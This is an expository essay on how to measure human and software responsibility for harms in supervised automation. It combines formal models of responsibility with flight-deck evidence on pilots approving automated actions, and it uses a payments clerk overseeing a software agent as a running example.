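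The verdict therefore depends on how the outcome is defined, and someone has to choose that definition before drawing the tree. Mohsen and Naumov face the same choice in an example with three lakes and three factories. Each factory must dump its waste in one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories use it. A factory can always protect the fish in one lake by using another, but that may kill the fish there. They therefore count the death of fish in any lake as the harm. For the clerk, a fair definition of the outcome should likewise cover every error the job requires the clerk to avoid, including refusing honest invoices.

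Better information can make the clerk responsible under the wider definition too. If the screen also shows the account number from the supplier's last payment, and a changed number reliably indicates a forgery, the clerk can tell the two situations apart and therefore knows a strategy that handles both correctly.

Knowledge also complicates the gap theorem. If every path has a dictator who knows how to force each outcome, there are no gaps. If there are no gaps, every path has a dictator who knows how to force at least one outcome and could force the other, perhaps without knowing how. Naumov and Tao found counterexamples to the converse of each statement, so the absence of gaps is a weaker condition than the first kind of elected dictatorship and a stronger one than the second.

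### Writing the question in strategic logic

Researchers often write such claims in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for what players can bring about over time. The formula ⟨⟨clerk⟩⟩ □ ¬loss means that the clerk has a strategy that ensures a loss never happens, whatever the others do. The double brackets enclose the player or group with the strategy, the box means "always", and the hooked sign means "not". A circle in place of the box would mean "at the next step".

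If chance counts as another opponent, the formula distinguishes the three arrangements. Suppose the agent has just acted on an invoice the clerk knows is forged, and chance has not yet settled whether the clerk is at the desk. At that moment, the formula is true under approval. It is false under veto, but becomes true if the clerk turns out to be at the desk. Under abort with an unreliable recall, it is false throughout.

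Yazdanpanah and colleagues use ATL to define responsibility for groups as well as individuals. A group is responsible for a harm if the harm happened, the group could have prevented it from some earlier state, and no smaller part of the group could have done so from that state. Suppose the finance director can lift the clerk's objections, but cannot stop a payment unless the clerk objects first. Neither can be sure of stopping a payment alone, but together they can, so they are responsible as a pair. The researchers then divide responsibility among individuals using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result.

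When a player lacks information, "has a strategy" can mean two things. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes objective ability, where the strategy must work from the actual state, from subjective ability, where it must work from every state the player considers possible. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) uses the subjective reading and extends it to groups, whose strategy must work from every state that at least one member considers possible.

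Although Yazdanpanah and colleagues say that a responsible group must have been able to prevent the harm given what it knew, their formal definition requires a strategy to work only from the actual state. Read literally, it makes Bob responsible for losing, because "take the right straw" is a uniform strategy and would have won if the winning straw was on the right. It also makes the clerk responsible, even if the harm includes leaving honest suppliers unpaid, because "refuse" is a uniform strategy and was the correct move for the forged invoice. Someone who investigates a loss already knows which invoice was forged and can easily slip into this objective reading. The subjective reading is fairer to the clerk because it uses only what the clerk could know at the time.

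Checking a small tree takes little computing power, but larger arrangements can be much harder to check because the number of endings can grow exponentially with the number of players. Jiang and Naumov showed that there is probably no efficient general method for finding gaps or diffusion when a compact formula describes the arrangement, even if each player acts only once.

### Removing the last chance

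Counterfactual responsibility does not cover people who settle a matter when someone else might have settled it the same way. Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, illustrates this with the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court had sentenced to 100 years in prison for murder. Beach could go free only if the state's clemency board recommended it and the governor then agreed. A refusal by the board would settle the matter, but the board would not be counterfactually responsible for keeping Beach in prison, because the governor might have refused even if the board had recommended clemency.

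Shi therefore defines a second form, responsibility for seeing to it that something happens. The player must be able to guarantee the outcome from the start, keep that ability throughout, and make the move that removes the last chance of any other outcome. A board that refuses clemency meets all three conditions. So does a payment agent that overlooks the electricity bill, since it could always guarantee that the bill went unpaid, and its failure to propose the payment removed the last chance of the bill being paid.

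Shi proved that in a two-player game, someone is always responsible in one of the two senses unless the outcome was inevitable. This closes the gap over the electricity bill by making the software responsible, so the gap returns if software cannot bear responsibility. Chance can also reopen it. Suppose the agent proposes an honest payment under approval, but an accident keeps the clerk away until after the due date. Neither player is responsible in either sense, because chance removed the last opportunity to pay on time.

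A simpler version of seeing-to-it helps with the clerk who ignored the recall notice. Mohsen and Naumov describe the responsible player as whoever removed the last possibility of avoiding the harm. A clerk who lets the time for a recall run out is therefore responsible, while one who requests the recall in time is not, even if the other bank fails to return the money. Under counterfactual responsibility, neither clerk is responsible.

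Shi's stricter version also clears both clerks if the tree begins before the payment, because the agent might never have paid and so the clerk could not yet guarantee a loss. Shi wants this condition because of cases such as a doctor who neglects a patient in danger for six days and provides a cure on the seventh. The treatment settled the outcome, but the patient could have died earlier, so the doctor does not deserve credit for guaranteeing the recovery. But if the tree begins when the clerk receives the notice, the clerk who ignores it is responsible even under Shi's definition. An investigator should therefore state where the tree begins and why.

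With three or more players, there can be outcomes for which nobody is responsible in either sense. While Beach's petition was pending, Montana's legislature considered a bill that would let the governor grant clemency without the board. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency, neither would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The board could not have guaranteed that outcome from the start, because the legislature might have let the governor bypass it. But the legislature would have been responsible for this gap in responsibility, because it could have prevented the gap by passing the bill. Shi calls this higher-order responsibility. The state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor freed Beach that November.

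Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that goes unreviewed. If a reviewer was assigned, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned, the chair of the programme committee has second-order responsibility, meaning that the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the missing review. Jiang and Naumov proved that if n players each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier moves, then whenever the rules are violated, someone is responsible at some order up to n.

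A clerk whose objections the finance director can lift can still have second-order responsibility. If the clerk stays silent and a forged invoice is paid, neither person had a sure way to stop the payment. But if the clerk had objected, either the payment would have stopped or the director would have been responsible for releasing it. So if we don't count the software, the silent clerk is responsible for the responsibility gap.

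The company can be in the same position when it chooses the arrangement. Suppose it chose veto over approval, and a forged payment went out while an accident kept the clerk away. Approval would have guaranteed that the clerk was responsible for any forged payment, though the company might still have paid one, because the clerk might have approved it. If the software again doesn't count, the company is second-order responsible for the loss, because it chose the arrangement that made the gap possible.

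## Measuring how much harm the operator can prevent

A test for a sure strategy gives the same result for a recall that works 99 times in 100 as for one that never works, because neither is certain to work. To choose between approval, veto and abort, the company needs to know what share of wrong payments its clerk will stop under each. After a loss, it may also want to know how much the clerk contributed to it.

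### The share of wrong payments that each arrangement stops

Three probabilities are enough for a first estimate:

- **a** is the chance that the clerk looks at a payment in time.
- **d** is the chance that the clerk recognises a wrong payment on looking at it.
- **s** is the chance that a recall works.

Under approval, a wrong payment goes out only if the clerk looks at it and fails to recognise the mistake, which has a probability of a(1 − d). To stop the payment under veto, the clerk has to look at it and recognise the mistake. Under abort, the recall also has to work. The table applies the formulas to a careful clerk and a rushed one, using invented values, with s set to 0.5 for both.

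| Arrangement | Share of wrong payments stopped | Careful clerk (a = 0.6, d = 0.7) | Rushed clerk (a = 1, d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1 − a(1 − d) | 82% | 10% |
| Veto | a·d | 42% | 10% |
| Abort | a·d·s | 21% | 5% |

With the careful clerk, approval stops about eight of the day's ten wrong payments, veto about four and abort about two. The gap between approval and veto is always 1 − a, the share of payments that nobody looks at. Approval's whole advantage over veto therefore comes from delaying those payments, which here also delays 40% of the 990 sound payments, or 396 a day.

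The company can't leave 400 invoices a day in the queue forever. If the clerk later works through the backlog with the same care, 30% of the wrong invoices in it will go out, and the share of wrong invoices that approval has stopped will fall from 82% at the end of the first day to 70%.

The company might instead tell the clerk to clear the queue every day, which would cut the average time for each invoice from 48 seconds to 29. Then a = 1, and approval and veto both stop a share of wrong payments equal to d, because the clerk always answers and the default never applies. If the hurry cuts d from 0.7 to 0.1, approval stops only 10% of wrong payments, compared with 42% for the careful clerk with a veto. A clerk who clears the whole queue under approval would need to recognise more than 42% of wrong payments to do better.

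The company can estimate *a* from its screen logs, *d* from planted invoices and *s* from its record of past recalls. But *a* may be much lower for forgeries than the average for all invoices, because a fraudster who knows when the clerk has lunch can send forgeries then. The formulas also count invoices rather than dollars, and they leave out genuine invoices that the clerk refuses by mistake.

### Counting the changes needed to make one person decisive

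The prevention formulas describe a long run of payments. Other measures give a person a degree of responsibility for a single loss. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate theirs with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was decisive, but it would be odd to say that none of the voters helped bring about the victory. Chockler and Halpern set the degree of responsibility at

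1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person's action. In the 6–5 election N is 0, and each supporter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters would have to switch sides first, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. A person whose action was not a cause at all has a degree of 0.

Suppose that any one of three clerks can release a payment, and all three approve the same forged invoice. A clerk's refusal would have stopped the payment only if the other two had also refused, so each clerk's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the company had required all three approvals, any one clerk could have blocked the payment, and each would have a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

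The degree of responsibility is based on the actual facts, including those the person didn't know. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by their probability. If the person ought to have known more, they suggest using what the person should have believed. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

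A clerk who can't tell wrong invoices from sound ones, and knows that ten in 1,000 are wrong, has a degree of blame of 0.01 for approving a wrong one. If the screen shows a warning that is right half the time, the degree rises to 0.5.

This also helps with a clerk who recognises a forged payment from the notice and does nothing. If we treat the other bank's willingness to return the money as a fixed fact that the clerk doesn't know, the degree of blame equals the chance that a recall would have worked, so it is 0.5 for a recall that works half the time.

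Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives that a person had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring both in. They begin with how much more likely the harm was after the chosen action than after an alternative:

max(0, P(harm after the action) − P(harm after the alternative))

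For the clerk who ignores the notice, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is the measure of blame closest to the prevention formulas, because it depends on how much a different action would have lowered the risk.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider the harm the alternative would have caused. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the difference in probability is 1, but most people would not blame Bob for Tom's death. Likewise, a clerk could prevent all forged payments by refusing every invoice, but 990 honest suppliers would then go unpaid, so we should not blame the clerk much for not refusing them all.

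### Dividing responsibility among several people

Suppose a forged invoice can be paid in two ways. A clerk can enter it and a supervisor can release it, or the finance director can pay it directly. No one acting alone can be sure of preventing the payment, but the director can prevent it together with either the clerk or the supervisor.

If we measure each person by the smallest group that could prevent the payment, as Chockler and Halpern's approach suggests, all three get 1/2. But the director belongs to both groups, and neither can do without the director. Baier and colleagues take this into account by using the Shapley value. Imagine the three people joining a group one at a time, in every possible order, and count how often each person's arrival first makes the group able to prevent the harm:

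responsibility = (orders in which the person's arrival makes prevention possible) / (all orders)

Three people can arrive in six orders. The director completes a group in the four orders where someone else has already arrived. The clerk does so only in the order director, clerk, supervisor, and the supervisor only in the order director, supervisor, clerk. The director's responsibility is therefore 2/3, and the clerk and supervisor have 1/6 each. Baier and colleagues get the same figures for three prison guards in a situation with the same structure.

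These figures measure forward responsibility, which depends on what groups could guarantee from the start, before anyone acts. Backward responsibility concerns one actual course of events, and Baier and colleagues distinguish two kinds:

- **Strategic backward responsibility** belongs to the smallest groups that, at some point along the way, had a sure means of preventing the harm, given what they knew.
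- **Causal backward responsibility** holds everyone else's plans and the relevant chance events fixed. It belongs to the smallest groups that could then have changed the result, even if they didn't know it.

Suppose the clerk enters the forged invoice, the supervisor refuses to release it, and the director, who knows all this, pays it anyway. Only the director could have stopped the payment at that point, so the director has a strategic responsibility of 1. If the director would not have paid an invoice that the clerk had never entered, the clerk could also have prevented the payment, and the clerk and the director each have a causal responsibility of 1/2.

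Baier and colleagues proved that, in games where players remember what they have seen and done, a group has forward responsibility if and only if it contains a strategically responsible group for every course of events that ends in harm, and no smaller part of the group meets this condition. A company can therefore check at the design stage whether a particular group will always include someone who could have prevented the harm.

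The Shapley value is useful for comparing people within one arrangement, but it is a poor guide to which arrangement is safer. If the clerk is at the desk and knows the invoice is forged, the clerk and the payment agent each have a forward responsibility of 1/2 under both approval and veto. Like the yes-or-no test, the method also requires certainty.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* keeps the Shapley value but replaces certainty with probability. In its main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If they brake, the first has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash.

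The calculation compares the risk of a crash depending on which cars do their best to avoid it. If neither car brakes, the risk is 1. If only the first brakes it is 0.2, if only the second brakes it is 0.6, and if both brake it is 0.12. The first car's failure to brake therefore raises the risk by 0.48 if the second brakes (from 0.12 to 0.6) and by 0.8 if it doesn't (from 0.2 to 1). The average of these increases, 0.64, is the first car's responsibility. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. Together the cars are responsible for 0.88, and neither is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is unavoidable even if both brake.

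We can apply this to an agent that pays a forged invoice and a clerk who ignores the notice. If the agent had not paid, there would have been no loss, whatever the clerk did. Once the agent has paid, the clerk's silence raises the chance of a loss from 0.5 to 1. The clerk's effect is therefore 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and the average gives the clerk a responsibility of 0.25 and the agent 0.75. If a recall worked 99 times in 100, the clerk's responsibility would rise to 0.495. The method assumes that everyone else would have tried to prevent the harm, and that players can see the current state of the game. A designer who doubts that the clerk would recognise the forgery has to add that uncertainty to the model.

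### Measuring what the operator adds to the software

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, argue that measures such as 1/(N + 1) are of limited use to designers because they describe only one known set of past actions. A designer needs to know how much the operator will contribute on average over many future cases. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they measure the part of the result that the automation does not determine.

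Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the software's classification of a case and X the operator's choice. If the operator's choice settles the outcome, then

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X) is our uncertainty about the operator's choice, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the software's classification. H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together. An operator who always follows the software scores 0, and one whose choices are unrelated to the software's classifications scores 1.

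Suppose the software marks half of a batch of doubtful invoices "pay" and half "hold", and the clerk follows nine in ten of each kind. H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, and H(X,Y) is 1.47 bits. The clerk's responsibility is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or 47%. The score would be the same whether the clerk overruled the software only when it was wrong or clicked the wrong button at random one time in ten. ResQu therefore measures the operator's influence on the result, which can be large even if the operator prevents no harm.

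Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets but leaves the final choice to a human. They rated the human and the machine by sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human's responsibility fell below 20%. When the two were equally sensitive, it was 40–60% if their sensitivity was high and 60–80% if it was low. A human with the final word on every target could still have little influence, because a rational human would usually accept the answer of a more sensitive machine.

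The ResQu model gives the same score to a human who must authorise each attack and one who must cancel it, because it leaves out time and assumes that the human always makes a choice. The prevention formulas also give equal results for approval and veto when a, the probability that the clerk looks, is 1. When the clerk sometimes fails to look, the results differ by 1 − a, which ResQu does not capture. Douer and Meyer's weapon calculations also assume stable probabilities, a rational human who knows how good the machine is, and separate sources of information for human and machine.

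### Do people behave as the model predicts?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Forty per cent of the items were defective. These tended to be longer than the good ones, but the lengths overlapped, so students could not be certain which items were defective. A red or green light showed a classification system's output, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

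Half of the students saw lengths that overlapped a lot, which made them poor judges, and half saw lengths that were easier to tell apart. Everyone worked through 100 items with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. The researchers calculated the students' responsibility twice, once from the model's predictions and once from the students' actual choices. They also asked the students how much they had contributed, and converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 7.

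| Student | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor judge | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good judge | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good judge | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Poor judges with a strong system made the largest error. They should have followed it almost always, but they overrated their own ability and relied on the system too little. They were less accurate than the system alone would have been, so their extra responsibility made the results worse.

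In a second experiment, 30 students who were poor at judging the items themselves used two strong systems. One balanced false alarms against missed defects in the same way as the students' incentives. The other was so cautious that it showed a red light for about 80% of items, including 65% of the good ones. The model predicted a responsibility of 12% with the first system and 73% with the cautious one. The students' measured responsibility was 43% and 85%, and their felt responsibility was 2.3 and 4.2. They relied less on a strong system when its balance between false alarms and missed defects didn't match their incentives.

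Across the six averages from both experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured responsibility was 0.98, and between measured and felt responsibility it was 0.94. The model therefore ranked the conditions well, but it was less good at predicting the level of responsibility, since two of the six measured values were more than 30 percentage points above the predictions. The students' sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. The task was also much easier to learn than the clerk's job, where only one invoice in 100 is wrong.

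### Where the measures disagree

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the ResQu model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full tank is empty. If the operator then starts the wash, detergent ruins the milk, which costs an average of 5,040 shekels. The operator can climb up and look inside first, but this takes 15 minutes, and the production delay costs 750 shekels.

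An alert is true 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator suspects that an alert is false, the alert is true more than 99.7% of the time. In that case, starting the wash has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with nearly 750 for checking, so the best policy is always to follow the alert. An operator who does so has a ResQu score of zero.

Douer and colleagues asked five employees about an operator who followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator assigned that person little responsibility for the loss, but the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker assigned that person all or nearly all of it. The researchers describe these answers as anecdotal.

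The other measures also give conflicting results for this case. The table compares the dairy operator with the clerk who recognises a forged payment but ignores the notice. The comparison assumes that a recall works half the time and that only the dairy operator could have stopped the wash.

| Measure | Main assumption | Clerk who ignores the notice | Dairy operator who follows a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
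| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | All relevant facts are known | 1 if the bank would have returned the money, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame | We know what the person believed or should have believed | 0.5 | Below 0.003 |
| Strategic share (Baier and colleagues) | Only certain prevention counts | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilistic Shapley share | Everyone else would have tried to prevent the harm | 0.25 | Below 0.003 |
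| ResQu | Many similar cases with stable probabilities | No score for a single case | 0 |

The dairy operator has a higher strategic share than the clerk, but a far lower degree of blame and probabilistic share. The clerk knew about the forgery and passed up a 50% chance of recovering the money. The dairy operator could certainly have saved the milk but had almost no reason to think it needed saving. To be certain of never washing a full tank, the operator would have to check all of the roughly 144 alerts that the tanks produce each day, which would take 36 hours at 15 minutes each.

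## Requiring approval before each action: evidence from the flight deck

In the payments example, approval stops more wrong payments than a veto only because an invoice that nobody looks at stays unpaid. This advantage almost disappears on a flight deck. Air traffic controllers expect a reply to each instruction, and two pilots are there to give it, so nearly every action that needs approval gets an answer. The value of approval then depends on how often pilots recognise an action they should refuse, and experiments in flight simulators suggest that they often fail to recognise one.

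### What consent was meant to secure

Billings described a range of cockpit arrangements in which shared control and management by delegation fall between manual flying and management by consent. Under shared control, computers modify the pilot's inputs before those inputs reach the aircraft's control surfaces. Under management by delegation, the pilot tells the autopilot to hold a heading or change altitude. Management by consent leaves more to the automation than either, because the pilots set goals and approve each stage instead of giving every order.

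Billings thought that requiring consent would relieve pilots' boredom, make them aware of what the automation was about to do, and let them refuse an action that was sensible in general but wrong at that moment. Billings also thought consent might become more important once "smart" software began to advise on decisions or make them, because people would need to watch such software closely for a long time, and requiring consent was one way to do so.

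Billings also predicted that pilots would resent, and find ways around, any task that existed only to check that they were still in the cockpit. A request for consent therefore has to concern something that matters to the flight. Irreversible actions are one candidate. The designers of the MD-11 chose not to fully automate tasks that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission.

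Billings suggests that designers of future aircraft should consider requiring confirmation for certain actions by pilots as well as by automation. He describes two cases in which pilots shut off the fuel to both engines of a twin-engine aircraft shortly after take-off, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controls.

### What pilots preferred

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes an experiment that grew partly out of Olson and Sarter's survey of airline pilots. They had asked 206 pilots to compare management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

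Low criticality is a good reason to stop requiring approval, since a mistake then does little harm. Time pressure is a more doubtful reason. It leaves the pilot less time to answer requests, but also less time to notice and object to a bad action, which goes ahead by default under management by exception. Freeing the pilot from answering requests helps only if the automation is usually right and its occasional errors are tolerable.

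The survey also showed that pilots do not always find it easy to use their control over automation. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at some time, and substantial numbers found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that more than 75% of the problems pilots described with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, while far fewer came from taking manual control. A pilot who refuses a proposed route may therefore have to program another, which gives the pilot a reason to approve the first one if approval takes one button press and reprogramming takes several minutes.

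### Eight descents with a hidden conflict

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in a simulator. During each descent the pilots received clearances, which are a controller's instructions or permissions to fly a particular route, altitude or speed. These arrived by data link, as digital messages that the aircraft's computers could use directly, and the pilots had to decide whether to let the automation carry them out.

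Every scenario contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. In a goal conflict, something was wrong with the clearance itself. In an implementation conflict, the automation carried out the clearance in a way the pilot did not expect or want. The table divides both types further. The impossible descent and the runway change are the researchers' own examples, and the others are illustrations.

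| Conflict | On the flight deck | In the payments office |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance would break a speed limit | The agent proposes to pay a supplier that the company has suspended |
| Impossible goal | The clearance tells the aircraft to "descend" to an altitude above it | The agent proposes to pay from an account that the company has closed |
| The automation does less than expected | The computer loads the new altitude but not the new speed | The agent pays only part of the invoice |
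| The automation does more than expected | A change of runway also deletes the altitude limits for the descent | Paying the invoice also replaces the supplier's stored account number |
| The automation does it differently | The aircraft descends later and more steeply than the pilot wants | The agent pays in the wrong currency |

The researchers also varied time pressure, whether the display used text or graphics, and whether the clearance loaded automatically into the systems that fly the aircraft.

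Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did worse on implementation conflicts than on goal conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Consent gave them the right to refuse an action, but they could do little to prevent one when they didn't know what they were agreeing to.

All eight scenarios also contained a conflict, which gave pilots good reason to start looking for the next one. They have less reason to look on an airline flight, where most clearances are sound, so the experiment may overstate how well they detect conflicts. On the other hand, the researchers designed the conflicts to be hard to spot, and the result does not give a detection rate for ordinary flying.

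### Why pilots agreed

A person can detect a problem by checking for something expected or by noticing something unexpected. Olson's doctoral dissertation on this research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), attributes the missed conflicts to failures of both kinds of detection. Pilots could not predict well enough what the automation would do, and the displays did not draw their attention to what it was doing.

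These failures combine in the runway change. Suppose a controller has told a crew to cross certain points at certain altitudes, and then moves the aircraft to a parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, the 757's flight management computer deletes the altitude limits, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits wrong. But with a parallel runway, the controller expects the pilot to keep them. Olson explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check particular instruments to confirm that the automation is doing what they asked. In this case the new runway appears as expected, so the pilot never looks for the missing limits.

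Extra actions are harder to catch than omissions because pilots check for the changes they requested. A pilot who asks for two changes and gets only one will probably notice the omission when trying to confirm the second, but won't be checking for a change they never requested.

Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page containing the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. The computer also holds far more data than it can display at once, so a pilot has to realise that a piece of information matters and remember which page shows it.

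Time pressure made both kinds of checking worse. Olson cites a review of earlier experiments in which hurried people used less information or used it more superficially, gave more weight to the sources they considered important, and tended to stick to one strategy. A pilot who has checked the runway and has a few seconds left is unlikely to search another page for a deletion when the screen shows no sign of one.

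Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the data-link system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. According to the dissertation, pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, but so, more surprisingly, did pilots with low trust in the automation. Warning operators to distrust the automation may therefore do little to improve their checks.

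### What a request must show

An approval request should show every change that a "yes" will cause, including deletions and changes to settings that the operator didn't mention. For the runway change, the request should show the new runway, 27 left, and show that all altitude limits for the descent will be deleted, listing each one. The clerk should see "Pay $4,200 and replace the stored account number" if the agent will do both.

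The request should also show the current state beside the proposed one. An instruction to descend to 12,000 feet looks normal until the pilot sees that the aircraft is at 10,000. Olson recommends a picture over a table of numbers when the operator has to combine several figures, such as when judging a descent path. Olson also wants automation to show why it is acting, not just what it is doing, because its goals can come from the pilot, the aircraft's designers or a computer on the ground. Pilots know least about the goals they did not set. Colour, sound or brightness should draw attention to an unusual change, but this does not work if the screen highlights everything.

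A request can be out of date as well as incomplete. Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3* describes an Alaska Airlines flight on 12 September 2017 whose communications unit failed to deliver an instruction to climb. On the next flight, after a reset had fixed the fault, the unit delivered the old message as if it were new, and the crew climbed 1,000 feet. The pilots had no sign that the instruction they approved was meant for an earlier flight. A request should therefore include its time of issue, and the system should reject it once it has expired.

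Software could also check for conflicts before it asks for approval. It can easily compare a cleared altitude with the aircraft's own, but other conflicts depend on what the pilots intend, which it cannot observe. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines 757 near Cali, Colombia, meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered "R", which the computer matched to a beacon near Bogotá. The computer turned the aircraft away from the airport without warning them, though a colleague would probably have questioned the turn. The crew took almost a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Olson describes an experimental system called the agenda manager, which infers pilots' goals from their statements and actions and compares them with the automation's goals. By 2001 it had been only partly successful.

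Automatic checks can make operators less likely to check for themselves. Billings found that pilots had come to rely on warning devices that designers had meant as a second line of defence. In two take-off accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews had apparently not checked the configuration of their aircraft, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. Similarly, if a payment screen flags every changed account number, the clerk may stop comparing the numbers and then be likely to miss a change when the flag fails. When the company tests the clerk with planted invoices, it should include some that the software does not flag.

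### How much one approval should cover

A single approval for a whole descent, as on the A320, works as long as the pilots can roughly foresee the automation's adjustments. The runway change doesn't meet this condition, because a pilot who agrees to a new runway has formed no opinion about the altitude limits. The computer nevertheless treats that agreement as a decision about both.

A reasonable rule is that one approval covers the steps an operator would expect to follow from it, and anything else of consequence needs a separate one. The computer cannot determine whether the pilot wants to keep the altitude limits, so designers must either guess in advance or have the software display the prompt "Keep the current altitude limits?" In the payments office, a clerk might approve a batch of routine bills together, but changing a supplier's account number should need its own approval because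 it affects every later payment to that supplier.

Recent problems with data link show that a crew can easily accept a route correctly but forget a further step on which a safe departure depends. Controllers in the United States now send some clearances through Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC). One message, the partial reroute, clears an aircraft to a waypoint by way of others. *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* (AIN, 2023) explains that, for certain partial reroutes, the crew must enter the standard departure procedure by hand each time a revised message arrives. Some pilots also mistook the message for permission to fly straight to the waypoint. *CPDLC Gotcha* (Shieff, 2023) reports 20 deviations at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey in 2022 that occurred because crews did not reload the departure procedure.

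Splitting everything into separate requests would create a different problem, because it can leave too little time to read each one properly. CHIRP's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) growing pains*, from a British confidential reporting programme, warns controllers against sending messages faster than crews can process them alongside their other tasks. A long message, however, can hide a change. The same publication reprints the account of a pilot who received a new route with the words "Rest of route unchanged" and did not notice the part of the message that contained the route.

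The operator's limited attention is a reason to require approval for fewer actions and review each more carefully. If the company exempts 900 low-risk payments from approval, the clerk has nearly five minutes for each of the other 100, instead of 29 seconds. Suppose four of the day's ten wrong invoices are among the exempt payments and the clerk recognises 70% of the remaining six. The clerk then stops about four wrong payments, whereas the rushed clerk, who recognised only 10% of all ten, stopped one. The gain depends on choosing the exemptions well, and it shrinks if fraudsters learn which payments are exempt.

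### When automatic loading weakens the check

Computers can load a clearance without typing errors, which Olson describes as a common cause of deviations from controllers' instructions. Automatic loading also removes the risk that a pilot reads one altitude and enters another. *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), an alert from ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system, includes a captain's account of a crew that misread the altitude in a data-link departure clearance and deviated from it, though the alert adds that NASA lacked the details to verify such reports.

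But entering a clearance by hand also makes the pilot think about it. In the simulator, pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically were less aware of the aircraft's state and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, they were slow to respond or tried to fix the wrong problem. Some started troubleshooting the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty, although it was following the clearance.

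Automatic loading therefore protects against errors in copying a proposal but weakens protection against errors in the proposal itself. It is a good choice where the source is reliable and copying is the main danger. Where the proposal may be wrong, designers should find another way to make the operator compare it with the facts. They could load the clearance as a draft and require the pilot to check the predicted path before activating it. The payment screen could leave the account number blank until the clerk had looked up the supplier's last payment, at least for new or unusually large bills. If clerks had to do this for all 1,000 invoices, they would soon click through it without checking.

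The order of steps also matters. Over the North Atlantic, controllers may ask a crew to confirm its assigned route. OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks Crew Confusion and Errors* explains that if the crew replies before loading the new route, it sends back the old one. The FAA advises crews to load the route, verify that it matches the clearance and only then confirm it. Software could enforce that order by keeping the confirm button inactive until the crew has loaded the new route.

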